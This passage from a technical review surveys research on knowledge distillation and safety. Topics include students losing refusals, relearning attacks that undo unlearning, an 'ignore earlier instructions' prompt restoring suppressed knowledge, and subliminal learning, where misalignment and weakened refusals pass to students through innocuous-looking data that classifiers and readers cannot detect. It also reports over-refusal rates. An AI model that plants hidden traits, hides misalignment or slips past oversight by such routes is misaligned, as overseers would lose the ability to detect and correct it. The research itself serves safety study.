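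Distilling without the chat template also helps less than the table suggests, because every test in the table used that template. When HarmBench requests were sent without it, the Gemma student distilled without the template complied with 34.8% of them, compared with 17.8% before distillation and 27.6% for the student distilled with the template. Part of the damage had moved to prompts without the template, a format that ordinary users never see but anyone who downloads the weights can use.

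The team also looked inside the students. At a given layer, the refusal direction is the normalised difference between a model's average activations $h$ on harmful and on harmless prompts:

$$r = \frac{\mathbb{E}[h_{\text{harmful}}] - \mathbb{E}[h_{\text{harmless}}]}{\big\lVert \mathbb{E}[h_{\text{harmful}}] - \mathbb{E}[h_{\text{harmless}}] \big\rVert}$$

Distillation with the chat template rotated the refusal direction, leaving a cosine similarity to the original of 0.53 to 0.75, where 1 means no change. Without the template, the similarity stayed at 0.97 or above. This difference matches the overall pattern of the results but doesn't fully explain them, because the Llama student distilled without a template kept its refusal direction almost intact (0.97) and its rate on HarmBench still more than doubled.

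### Imitating a safe teacher's refusals

An obvious fix is to include harmful requests in the transfer set, with a safe teacher's refusals as the answers. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*. Their teacher was OpenAI's o1-mini, which gave unsafe answers to only 3.1% of their test prompts. They fine-tuned three students on its answers to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages. They then tested the students on 3,150 new prompts, also in ten languages, including some languages absent from the training data.

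| Student | Unsafe answers before | After all of o1-mini's answers | After simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

Repeated runs confirmed the rises for Gemma and Qwen, but the rise for Llama could have been due to chance. Larger students, with 12 to 14 billion parameters, also got worse, by 0.9 to 8.4 percentage points.

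The last column comes from a second attempt. A language model used as a judge classed 57% of o1-mini's answers as simple refusals and 33% as "boundary" answers, which engage with a sensitive subject but stay safe, for instance by discussing controversial history or steering a role-play away from harm. Training on the simple refusals alone made Llama and Qwen safer than they were originally and roughly halved the damage to Gemma. One plausible explanation is that the students saw only o1-mini's answers, not the reasoning that preceded them, so they could learn to engage with dangerous prompts without the judgement that kept the teacher's answers safe. But the simple refusals were also a much smaller dataset, so training on a random selection of answers of the same size would be a useful check.

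Zhang and colleagues offer two further explanations, that distillation amplified o1-mini's own weaknesses and that narrow training made the students forget what they had learned earlier. They compare the students only with their untrained versions, so they can't separate either explanation from the effect of fine-tuning on similar answers from any source. There is some evidence of forgetting, since all three students lost 5 to 8 points on a school mathematics test, and training on simple refusals alone didn't prevent this. Part of Qwen's decline in safety in Swahili and Javanese, which were missing from the training data, also came from its getting better at answering in those languages. Its share of unintelligible or irrelevant answers fell by about ten points, and unsafe answers replaced them.

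### Distilled reasoning models

Results are less uniform for students fine-tuned on written reasoning. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* compares four models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 with instruction-tuned models of the same size and family. In the safety comparison the paper highlights, the share of harmful requests handled safely fell from 80% to 20%. The next table gives results for each pair under neutral instructions, with the instruction-tuned model first. Toxicity is an average score out of 100 for continuations of offensive text. The other columns give the percentage of stereotyped answers and the percentage of refusals to judge short, harmless ethical scenarios.

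| Distilled student | Toxicity | Stereotypes | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 11.9 → 23.3 | 16 → 39 | 0 → 49.8 |
| Qwen 7B | 32.6 → 15.7 | 2 → 2 | 0 → 15.7 |
| Llama 8B | 8.1 → 19.7 | 0 → 1 | 1.1 → 41.1 |
| Qwen 14B | 27.4 → 22.4 | 0 → 0 | 1.5 → 21.4 |

The paper reports a small average rise in toxicity, from 17.7 to 20.3, but the 17.7 average includes a fifth instruction-tuned model that has no distilled partner. Without that model, the baseline is 20.0 and the rise almost disappears. Under neutral instructions, stereotyping got much worse only in the smallest model, which accounts for nearly all of the reported increase. With instructions to ignore content policies, however, stereotyping rose in all four pairs, from an average of 1.8% to 8.8%.

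Over-refusal, meaning refusal of harmless requests, rose in every pair. I am cautious about that measure because another model in the same paper refused every question when given no worked examples and none when given five. That looks more like trouble with the answer format than excessive caution.

The distilled models protected privacy better than the instruction-tuned ones in a test that placed people's personal details in the prompt and then asked for them. They leaked the details in 81% of cases, compared with 86% for the instruction-tuned models. After three examples of such questions being answered, the distilled models leaked in 50% of cases and the instruction-tuned models in 97%. After three examples of refusals, the rates were 5% and 22%.

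None of these results isolates the effect of having a teacher. DeepSeek built these students from base models, not from the instruction-tuned models in the comparison, so the students may never have had the refusals they seem to have lost. The paper's separate fine-tuning group also trained on written reasoning, and it did worse on several measures, with an average toxicity of 41.9. Learning to reason at length could explain the results in both groups. Wang notes that a student can keep its teacher's style of refusing but refuse different requests, so a developer has to test both requests the student should refuse and requests it should answer.

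### Suppressed knowledge

If harmless training can easily undo refusals, the model must still have the knowledge behind the refused answers. Unlearning has the same problem. It is further training meant to remove one capability, such as knowledge useful for building weapons, while keeping the model's other capabilities. After most unlearning methods, the model behaves as if the capability were gone, but brief fine-tuning on relevant text brings it back. Researchers call this fine-tuning a relearning attack.

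Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, showed that even perfect behaviour doesn't guarantee that a capability has been removed. They trained one small model on a billion tokens each of English and Korean, and a second on the English alone. Korean stood in for the dangerous capability. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's probabilities on text in both languages, until the KL divergence was close to zero. They also trained a third model, starting from random weights, to match the same probabilities.

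All three models now gave nearly the same outputs. The team then fine-tuned each on Korean for up to 500 steps, about 8 million tokens, trying ten learning rates and using the one that worked best for the attacker. The formerly bilingual model recovered its Korean quickly. The model that had started from random weights learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. A second experiment, with multiplication and division as the unwanted capability, gave the same result.

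### Distilling into fresh weights

No developer has a perfectly ignorant model to imitate, so the team replaced it with an ordinary unlearned one. The procedure has two steps:

1. Suppress the capability in the original model. One of the three methods they tried, MaxEnt, trains the model towards a uniform distribution on unwanted text and towards normal predictions on the rest.
2. Distil the suppressed model into a student of the same design with random weights, using forward KL on the original pretraining data.

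MaxEnt raised the teacher's loss on Korean from 3.5 to 12.4, about the loss from guessing uniformly over the whole vocabulary, while its loss on English barely changed. Korean text stayed in the transfer set, so the student learned to make near-uniform predictions on it from the teacher's soft labels. These students relearned the removed capabilities much more slowly than their suppressed teachers, in some cases almost as slowly as models trained from scratch on filtered data. Their resistance to relearning depended on how well the teacher had been suppressed. In arithmetic, a method called RMU left its teacher with 62% accuracy on the wanted problems and 6.8% on the unwanted ones, compared with 80% and 1.3% for MaxEnt, and the RMU student was less resistant.

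"Resistant" here means slow to relearn. In arithmetic, even the model that had never seen multiplication or division reached about 50% under the strongest attack, according to team members in *distillation robustifies unlearning*, a LessWrong forum discussion of the paper.

According to the same discussion, the teacher needs suppressing because removing the unwanted text from the transfer set is not always enough. In a preliminary test on simple stories, the team removed that text and the student learned the unwanted material anyway. Suppose a teacher knows that a company has data centres in two cities, and the developer removes every sentence about the first. When a remaining sentence reaches "the company's data centre is in", the teacher gives both cities high probability, so the student learns about both. The student that learned to recognise threes without seeing one did so in much the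 same way. Filtering did work for English and Korean, where the two kinds of text share little context.

### Cost and partial randomisation

Distilling into random weights took as many training steps as the original pretraining. To reduce this, Lee and colleagues damaged the suppressed model instead of discarding it. Their method, UNDO, starts the student from

$$\theta_{\text{student}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N$$

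where $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its scale and $\alpha$ sets how much of the old model to erase. Distillation then repairs the damage. They scored robustness by where the result falls between the suppressed model (0) and one trained on filtered data (1), using performance $P$ after a relearning attack:

$$\text{robustness} = \frac{P_{\text{UNDO}} - P_{\text{suppressed}}}{P_{\text{filtered}} - P_{\text{suppressed}}}$$

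With a higher $\alpha$, the model was more robust but took longer to repair. At the strongest settings, UNDO matched a model trained from scratch on filtered data while using 60% to 80% of the computation. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas perfect filtering needs labels for all of it. The noise mattered little, and shrinking the weights alone also worked.

Damaging the weights only slightly may achieve less because a student that keeps enough of its teacher's weights returns to the teacher's solution, as in Stanton and colleagues' experiments. In UNDO, such a student would recover the hidden capability along with the wanted ones.

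A critic in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* called these results underwhelming because reaching a robustness of 0.5 took about 30% of the computation of training from scratch, when one might have hoped for 1%. Members of the team replied that better distillation techniques could reduce the computation, and that developers who already plan to distil would need little extra. The second point seems right for a developer who trains the student from random weights, but it doesn't apply to one who starts from an existing pretrained student.

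UNDO was less impressive on a realistic model, Gemma 2 2B. Lee and colleagues tested it with WMDP, a set of questions used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity. UNDO slowed relearning in every configuration, but it lowered accuracy on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, by about five points, and other methods reached a similar balance between safety and usefulness. Limited computation restricted the team to 300 million tokens of distillation, or 0.015% of the amount Google used for pretraining. With $\alpha$ at 0.25, MMLU accuracy fell from 55% to 49%. At 0.6, the value that had worked well in the small models, it fell to 25%, which is the level of random guessing. The team expects developers with more computation and the original data to get better results, but did not test this.

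### Unlearning without fresh weights

Later work has mostly tried to achieve the same robustness with less computation. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) also reports that existing methods are easy to undo, but attributes this to the collateral damage they do. In its experiments, robustness could collapse once unlearning had raised the loss on ordinary text by as little as 0.1%, so it makes the updates more selective. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) combines CIR with a second technique and reports less recovery after relearning, with MMLU scores about as good as before.

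Tendencies may be harder to remove than facts. *RepSelect* (2026) tested unlearning on knowledge of hazardous biology and on a tendency to help with animal abuse. Older methods seemed to remove the tendency, but a single pass of relearning restored it almost completely. The paper's more selective method resisted relearning better in three model families.

Two other methods use distillation without starting from fresh weights, and were tested against weaker attacks. *SHRED* (2026) trains a model on an edited version of its own predictions, and reports that the resulting model resists relearning from 40 examples over 200 steps, a far lighter attack than one using 8 million tokens. In *DUET* (2026), the teacher is a model with an added prompt that stops it answering questions about Harry Potter. The prompt lowered the teacher's score from 40.0 to 4.5, but an instruction to ignore earlier instructions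 brought it back to 37.6. The score of a student distilled from this teacher stayed low with or without that instruction, because the student had no prompt to ignore. This shows that the student resists a prompt, which is much easier to achieve than resisting retraining.

### Why the starting weights matter

Bruce Lee, the lead author of the distillation paper, argues in *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that robust unlearning with little compute may be impossible. In his view, the same weights support many behaviours, and unlearning mostly disconnects a capability from the outputs while leaving its underlying mechanism in place, so a little fine-tuning can reconnect it. A student with random weights has to develop its own mechanisms, and the suppressed teacher's outputs don't train it to develop the unwanted ones. Lee adds that damaging the weights is necessary but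 may not be enough, so developers still have to test the finished student with attacks. The later selective methods are some evidence against this argument, but they would have to survive equally strong attacks to refute it.

A second risk of sharing weights with the teacher is subliminal learning of hidden traits, because imitating the teacher on any data tends to pull the student's weights towards the teacher's. Lee therefore speculates that distilling a model that only pretends to be safe into a student with fresh weights might produce one that really is safe. Nobody has shown this, and it would work only if the teacher's outputs revealed nothing of what it hides. Fresh weights can't block information that the soft labels contain, as the data-centre example shows.

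Many language-model students start from a model pretrained on much the same text as the teacher, so they are not fresh in this sense. If that text included the dangerous material, the student is like the bilingual model in the first experiment. It can learn to imitate almost perfectly a teacher that lacks the knowledge, and still recover that knowledge after brief fine-tuning.

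## Traits passed on through unrelated outputs

A student that shares its teacher's starting weights can pick up a trait that appears nowhere in its training data, an effect called subliminal learning. The planted biases described earlier passed through ordinary answers, which might have contained visible traces of them, but in the best-known demonstration of subliminal learning, the training data were lists of numbers.

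### Numbers from a teacher that loves owls

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) used a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) to give a language model a preference for owls. They had this teacher continue short sequences of numbers and discarded any answer that was not a list of numbers in a strict format. They then fine-tuned the original model on the remaining answers, without the system prompt, and asked it in many different ways what its favourite animal was.

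The published tests covered several animals and trees. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), students mentioned their teacher's favourite over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students of a teacher with no favourite. Both groups trained on number lists from the same model, so neither training on numbers nor distillation itself explains the difference.

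Misalignment passed to students in the same way. One teacher had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code. Students trained on its number lists also became misaligned, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. In a more realistic test, a misaligned teacher wrote out its reasoning for mathematics problems. The researchers kept only correct solutions whose reasoning looked aligned, but students trained on them still became misaligned, while students of aligned teachers did not.

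Language models asked to classify the data could not reliably detect the traits, and neither could the researchers when they read many examples. Putting examples in a model's prompt, instead of training the model on them, did not reliably reveal the traits either.

The strongest evidence against a readable hidden message comes from students whose base model differs from the teacher's. Number lists from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher affected GPT-4.1 nano students but not Qwen2.5 students. If the numbers referred to owls in a code any capable model could read, the Qwen students should have changed too. Transfer also failed between most pairs of GPT models. The exception was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which the researchers think started from the same checkpoint. The *Nature* version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026), says that transfer requires base models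 that are the same or "behaviourally matched". Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, have since found some transfer, mostly much weaker, between models with different initial weights.

### Learning digits from noise

Cloud and colleagues reproduced the effect in a small digit classifier, where it is easier to see what happens, using a network with extra logits that don't correspond to any digit. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, repeated the experiment 100 times with different random initial weights. Their network has two hidden layers of 256 units and 13 outputs, ten for the digits and three extra. The teacher trains on 50,000 images of digits, with a loss that uses only the ten digit logits. The student starts from the same initial weights as the teacher and trains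 only to match the probabilities produced by the teacher's three extra logits on 60,000 images of random noise.

The student was trained without any digit images, labels or teacher logits for the digit classes, but it classified 55.3% of test digits correctly on average, compared with about 10% by chance. Individual runs ranged from 26% to 76%.

The extra logits contain information about digits because they depend on the hidden layers, which changed as the teacher learned to recognise digits. The weights that turn hidden activity into the extra logits did not change, because the teacher's loss does not depend on them. A student with the same starting weights has identical ones, so it can match the extra logits by changing its hidden layers as the teacher's changed. The student's weights for the digit outputs are never trained, but the teacher's hidden layers developed alongside output weights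 that started out the same, so those layers partly fit the student's outputs too. A student with different starting weights combines its hidden units differently, and could match the extra logits through changes unrelated to digits.

In Hinton and colleagues' missing-digit experiment, a student with any starting weights could have learned about the digit 3 from the soft labels, but only a student that started from the teacher's weights can learn from the three extra logits.

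### Why imitation moves the student towards the teacher

Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem about this. Let $\theta$ be the shared starting weights and $d$ the small change that turns them into the teacher's weights. For an input $x$, let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the outputs $f$ with respect to the weights. The teacher's outputs are then approximately

$$f(\theta + d, x) \approx f(\theta, x) + J d$$

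The student is still at $\theta$ and minimises half the squared distance between its outputs and the teacher's. The gradient of that loss is $-J^\top J d$, so one step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ moves the student by

$$\Delta = \eta\, J^\top J d$$

The inner product of the student's step with the teacher's change is

$$d^\top \Delta = \eta\, d^\top J^\top J d = \eta\, \lVert J d \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

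The product is a squared length, so it cannot be negative, and the student never moves away from the teacher on any input. It is zero only if the teacher's change has no first-order effect on its outputs for that input. With soft labels and cross-entropy, an extra matrix appears between $J^\top$ and $J$, but it cannot make the product negative. Training on sampled hard labels gives the same step on average, as long as the developer doesn't filter the samples.

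Moving towards the teacher's weights does not automatically mean acquiring its trait. The two are connected if the teacher got the trait from a small gradient step on some loss $L$, such as a loss that rewards loving owls. Then $d = -\varepsilon \nabla L(\theta)$, and the student's step changes that loss by about

$$\nabla L(\theta)^\top \Delta = -\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\, d^\top \Delta = -\frac{\eta}{\varepsilon}\, \lVert J d \rVert^2 \le 0$$

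To first order, imitating the teacher on any data at all either improves the student on the teacher's objective or leaves it unchanged.

The improvement may be tiny. Suppose a model has two weights, $w_1$ and $w_2$, both starting at zero, and the trait is the size of $w_1$. The teacher raises $w_1$ to 1. On two unrelated prompts, the model's outputs are $0.1w_1 + w_2$ and $0.1w_1 - w_2$. A student that imitates the teacher only on the first prompt changes $w_2$, which doesn't affect the trait, ten times as much as $w_1$. When it matches that output perfectly, it has acquired about 1% of the trait. If it imitates the teacher on both prompts, the changes to $w_2$ cancel, and a perfect match gives it the whole trait.

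The theorem covers one small step from shared weights, but real students take thousands. The first step changes the student's weights, and with them $J$, so the inequality may not hold for later steps. Common optimisers such as Adam rescale the gradient for each weight separately, and the resulting step may not satisfy the inequality. The theorem also does not directly cover the owl teacher, which has exactly the same weights as its student and differs only by a system prompt.

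### From one step to many

Kitkana and Arora tested the multi-step case by training the digit network with Adam. At each step they compared the gradient for matching the extra logits with the gradient for classifying digits. Their inner product was positive on 78% of steps, but the average cosine similarity was only 0.0075, so the gradients were almost perpendicular. Accuracy rose fastest early in training, when alignment was strongest.

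They then removed from each update any part that pointed towards better digit classification. Average accuracy fell to 10.1%, which is chance, while the student matched the extra logits as well as before. Some fall was expected because the intervention blocks digit learning to first order, but higher-order effects could still have taught the student digits and evidently did not. In this network, a very faint alignment therefore accounts for nearly all of the transfer because it persists for so many steps.

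### Steering vectors

A system prompt changes a language model's activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, propose that the owl prompt acts mainly as a steering vector, a fixed vector added to the activations that shifts the model's behaviour. Adding this vector is equivalent to changing a layer's biases, which are among its weights. If this proposal is right, the prompted teacher is close to the case the theorem covers.

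They measured one vector for the teacher and one for the student. Writing $h$ for the activations of the original model and $h_S$ for those of the student, on training prompts $x$,

$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h(\text{trait prompt}, x) - h(\text{neutral prompt}, x)\big], \qquad v_{\text{student}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h_S(x) - h(x)\big]$$

where the student's vector uses the neutral prompt throughout. During training on the teacher's numbers, the two vectors became closely aligned. For students trained on numbers from a teacher with a neutral prompt, the cosine similarity stayed at about 0.1.

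Interventions give better evidence than this alignment. When Blank and colleagues removed $v_{\text{teacher}}$ from the teacher's activations while it wrote numbers, almost none of the trait passed to students, although the teacher still had its prompt. When they removed the prompt and added the vector instead, the trait passed. In the trained student, resetting the activations along $v_{\text{student}}$ to their original values removed over half of the trait. They do not claim that the vector explains the whole effect.

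The steering account may also explain why some traits fail to transfer. For 16 animals, the researchers added each animal's vector to the original model and measured how often it then named that animal. In Qwen2.5, this frequency had a correlation of 0.75 with how often the trained students named the animal. The vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs had no effect, and students did not learn those preferences. Students even learned random vectors that correspond to no recognisable trait. On this account, the numbers always pass on the vector, but the student shows a preference only if the vector produces one when added to the original model.

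The correlation alone is weak support. Tang, Anand and Paulo found a similar correlation in Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, but could no longer detect it after controlling for the strength of each teacher's preference. Strong preferences may be easier to steer and to pass on.

In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) steered a teacher with a vector trained to make it produce a chosen phrase. The activations of a student trained on the teacher's number lists shifted along that vector. When the researchers steered later layers of the teacher, the shift moved to later layers of the student, and when they subtracted the vector instead, the student generally shifted the opposite way. They also recovered much of the original vector by training a single new one on the number lists while keeping the model frozen. Steered teachers passed on animal preferences in all four models tested,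 whereas prompted teachers clearly did so in only one. These results establish that number lists can encode a steering vector quite precisely, but they don't show how much of an ordinary prompt's effect takes the form of such a vector.

### Many weak correlations

The steering account describes what the student learns but says less about why number lists should contain it. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, start from an observed regularity in language models. For a system prompt $s$, a user prompt $p$ and a response $r$, the log-probability of the response is roughly an inner product of two vectors:

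$$\log \Pr[r \mid s, p] \approx \langle \phi(s), \psi(p, r) \rangle$$

The vectors have around 10,000 dimensions, which is few compared with the number of possible texts. Writing $\varnothing$ for an empty system prompt, the effect of the owl prompt on any response is then

$$\log \Pr[r \mid s, p] - \log \Pr[r \mid p] \approx \langle \phi(s) - \phi(\varnothing), \psi(p, r) \rangle$$

A teacher with the owl prompt tends to write responses that the prompt makes more likely, so this quantity is usually positive for its number lists. Fine-tuning makes those lists more likely without a system prompt by moving the student's default vector $\phi(\varnothing)$ towards $\phi(s)$, so the student begins to behave as if it had the owl prompt. In lecture notes also titled *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Syla and Li (2026) state that this explanation assumes fine-tuning leaves the vectors $\psi$ mostly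 unchanged and different models have similar ones.

Each list contributes very little to the student's shift towards owls. Suppose a list moves the student towards owls by 0.05 units on average, while its other peculiarities move the student about 1 unit at random in either direction. Over 100 lists, the systematic movement is 5 units and the random movement is about 10. Over 10,000 lists, the systematic movement is 500 units and the random movement is about 100. This fits the observation in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) that demonstrations usually use tens of thousands of examples.

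The theory predicts that traits can transfer even through data the teacher didn't write. Aden-Ali and colleagues took an existing preference dataset, in which each prompt comes with a better and a worse response, and kept the pairs for which a system prompt most increased a model's preference for the better response. Training on those pairs made students respond in Spanish, although the pairs contained no Spanish. The same method could also make students like a particular animal or adopt the persona of an evil ruler.

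In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), these selected pairs also increased sycophancy or misalignment in every student model tested, including those from other model families. Number lists mostly fail to pass on traits across families, which seems to conflict with the assumption that models have similar vectors $\psi$. Both could be true if models represent ordinary sentences in similar ways but number lists in more idiosyncratic ones.

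Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, show that part of the argument needs no assumption about vectors. They call the difference between a response's log-probability with and without the trait prompt its preference gap. Averaged over the responses of a teacher that has the prompt, the gap is a KL divergence:

$$\mathbb{E}_{r \sim \Pr[\cdot \mid s, p]}\big[\log \Pr[r \mid s, p] - \log \Pr[r \mid p]\big] = \mathrm{KL}\big(\Pr[\cdot \mid s, p]\,\|\,\Pr[\cdot \mid p]\big) \ge 0$$

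The average gap is therefore positive whenever the prompt changes what the teacher writes, even if only the numbers change. The student drifts towards the trait if the effect of these gaps accumulates faster than the noise from the rest of training.

In tests on Qwen and Llama, a response's gap barely predicted the effect of a single update on that response, with correlations of 0.05 to 0.27. Over 200 steps, the correlation between gap and drift was 0.77 to 0.85. Accumulation may explain only part of this difference, because the second set of correlations compares averages over ten large groups of responses, and averaging also removes noise. Qwen students trained on high-gap lists clearly acquired more of the trait, but the pattern was weak in Llama. A penalty on drift reduced malicious answers from 29.6% to 6.5%, which supports drift as a cause of the transfer.

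Liu and colleagues build on earlier work that located the signal in divergence tokens, the positions where teachers with different traits would write different next tokens. At most positions, an owl teacher and a cat teacher would write the same digit, so the student cannot learn from that digit which teacher it has. In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026), training on highly influential tokens that were not divergence tokens did not pass on the trait, though divergence tokens worked less well on the OLMo model.

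However, the signal need not lie in a few special tokens. In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) trained Llama-3.2-1B on uniformly random numbers, with no teacher, and estimated how much each number pushed the model towards naming elephants as its favourite animal. When they retrained it with the 27% of numbers with the most anti-elephant influence left out of the loss, the share of answers naming elephants rose from 17% to 80%. Leaving out the most pro-elephant numbers reduced the share almost to zero, and leaving out a random selection had little effect. When they ranked the numbers by influence and left out one tenth at a time, the effect changed gradually across the whole ranking, which suggests that many numbers contribute a little. The best numbers to leave out differed between models, and even between versions of one model trained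 with different random seeds.

In some models, the order of the numbers matters less than how often each one appears. Tang, Anand and Paulo replaced a biased teacher's numbers with random draws with the same frequencies. These sequences kept 40% to 92% of the original transfer in Pythia-160M, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models with a billion parameters.

Most of these explanations are compatible. A prompt can change a teacher's number frequencies slightly, the changes can be most visible at divergence tokens, and a student can reproduce them by learning something close to a steering vector. Researchers have not settled how concentrated the signal is or why it depends so much on the model.

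### Low-rank training

Most experiments on open models fine-tune the student with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). This method freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and trains only a small addition to it:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r} B A$$

$B$ has $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows. The rank $r$ limits how many directions the addition can use, and $\alpha$ sets the addition's scale. Full fine-tuning changes every weight freely.

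Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that subliminal learning is a fragile by-product of LoRA. In their tests, transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks (8 for cats and 64 for eagles), weaker at lower and higher ones, and absent with full fine-tuning. It also depended on the system prompt. A student trained at rank 32 on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers, with Qwen's default system prompt, mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers under that prompt, 20% under a ChatGPT prompt and 13% under an empty one. The original model mentioned them in 9%. In the cat and eagle students, most of the effect remained when the LoRA update was applied only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt.

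Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, reply that low ranks need higher learning rates. When they tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, the peak at intermediate ranks disappeared, and transfer fell steadily as rank increased. A rank-1 student trained on 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher named cats as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. These figures come from the learning rate that gave the most transfer while the student still wrote coherent text, so they don't represent a typical run.

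Other restrictions on training also increased transfer, as a low rank did. Rank-256 students trained on 10,000 lists hardly acquired the preference. When Feng and colleagues penalised large weight changes, these students acquired it about as strongly as unpenalised rank-8 students, or more so. Using more distinct number lists also increased transfer, but repeating a small set did not have the same effect. Fully fine-tuned students needed orders of magnitude more data than rank-2 students to acquire the preference. Feng and colleagues suggest that all these restrictions favour simpler solutions, and that adopting the teacher's preference may be the simplest way to predict its numbers.

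The steering account helps explain why. At rank 1, the addition can only push a layer's output along one fixed direction, by an amount that depends on the input, much like adding a steering vector. A student with less constrained updates can fit the same numbers without changing its favourite animal.

Blank and colleagues also reported that transfer requires an adaptive optimiser such as Adam, because a few LoRA weights with very large gradients otherwise dominate the updates. Nief and colleagues, Morgulis and Hewitt, and Tang, Anand and Paulo have since found transfer with plain gradient descent at suitable learning rates, and the last two groups also found it under full fine-tuning. Subliminal learning can therefore occur without LoRA, but LoRA makes it much stronger at the data sizes most studies use. Nief and colleagues' evidence that it depends on the system prompt still holds, so a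 developer could miss a trait by testing a student under a different system prompt from the one used in training.

### How much lost refusal passes on

An animal preference is harmless, so König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, measured a trait that matters for safety. They weakened a teacher's refusals by subtracting a multiple of its refusal direction from its activations. The teacher then answered up to 1,000 harmless prompts, and a student of the same model trained on its answers. A control student trained on the unaltered teacher's answers to the same prompts. If $a$ is the percentage of harmful requests that succeed, the transfer ratio is

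$$\tau = \frac{a_{\text{student}} - a_{\text{control student}}}{a_{\text{teacher}} - a_{\text{unaltered teacher}}}$$

A ratio of 0 means none of the teacher's loss of refusals passed to the student, and 1 means all of it did. The table gives the percentage of 100 harmful requests that succeeded. It leaves out the mildest setting, where the teachers changed too little for a reliable ratio.

| Steering strength | Llama-2 teacher | Qwen2.5 teacher | Llama-2 student | Qwen2.5 student | Llama-2 ratio | Qwen2.5 ratio |
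|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 4 | 2 | 6 | – | – |
| 0.10 | 14 | 23 | 1 | 12 | −0.08 | 0.32 |
| 0.15 | 45 | 59 | 5 | 25 | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| 0.20 | 94 | 83 | 25 | 41 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| 0.25 | 97 | 92 | 33 | 60 | 0.32 | 0.61 |

Qwen students refused less with every increase in their teacher's steering. Llama students stayed almost as safe as the control until their teacher complied with nearly everything. König and colleagues interpret this as a threshold that depends on how firmly each model learned to refuse. They point out that Qwen students changed at the same steering strengths that left Llama students unaffected, but the refusal directions of the two models can differ in length, so the same strength may not steer both equally. The difference remains when teachers are compared by their behaviour, which is a safer comparison. A Llama teacher that complied with 45% of harmful requests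 produced a student that complied with 5%, while a Qwen teacher that complied with 59% produced a student that complied with 25%.

The control students show that training on harmless answers did not by itself cause the loss. But the answers were ordinary prose, and a teacher with weakened refusals may write in a more compliant style even on harmless subjects. A student could learn that style from the text itself, which would make the transfer less subliminal than with numbers. The researchers also note that they did not steer teachers in a random direction for comparison, so some of the students' loss might come from disturbing the teacher in any way. At the strongest setting, 19% of the Llama teacher's outputs were degenerate, so the ratio of 0.25 is more trustworthy than 0.32.

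### Which traits pass on

Students often acquire a related trait instead of the teacher's own. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) gave teachers favourite colours, cities or animals, 30 of each, and measured how much the probability of every possible answer rose in the student. A teacher that preferred emerald could raise its student's preference for green more than for emerald. Across 900 comparisons, some other answer gained more than the teacher's favourite in 75.3% of cases, and an answer from the same group, such as another shade of green, did so in 56.4%. Related traits tended to rise together whether the students trained on numbers, random tokens, chemical element symbols, mathematics solutions or Python code. Differences between traits became clearer as training went on. A test for the teacher's exact trait can therefore miss much of what the student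 has learned.

More complicated traits transfer less clearly. Cloud and colleagues acknowledge that preferences for particular animals and trees are simple traits, and Morgulis and Hewitt describe the misalignment that students acquire in this way as modest and diffuse. Using steered teachers, Morgulis and Hewitt raised the probability that students gave to whole false statements, such as that Barack Obama is the CEO of Apple, but it remained low.

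Training on numbers can affect how a model handles images. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, used Qwen3-VL, which processes both text and images. After students trained on 100,000 number lists, their internal representations of unrelated pictures, such as clouds, moved towards those of pictures of the teacher's favourite thing. For animals and colours, the average movement was about 5% of the distance between pictures of that thing and pictures of others in its category. The researchers also used the students to encode prompts for an image generator. When the student's teacher favoured cats, requests for "My favorite cute creature" produced cats 8.9 percentage points more often. Students whose teachers favoured a colour or art style hardly changed the pictures. The researchers attribute this to the generator, which takes an object's colour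 from a single word in the prompt but chooses an animal based on the whole prompt.

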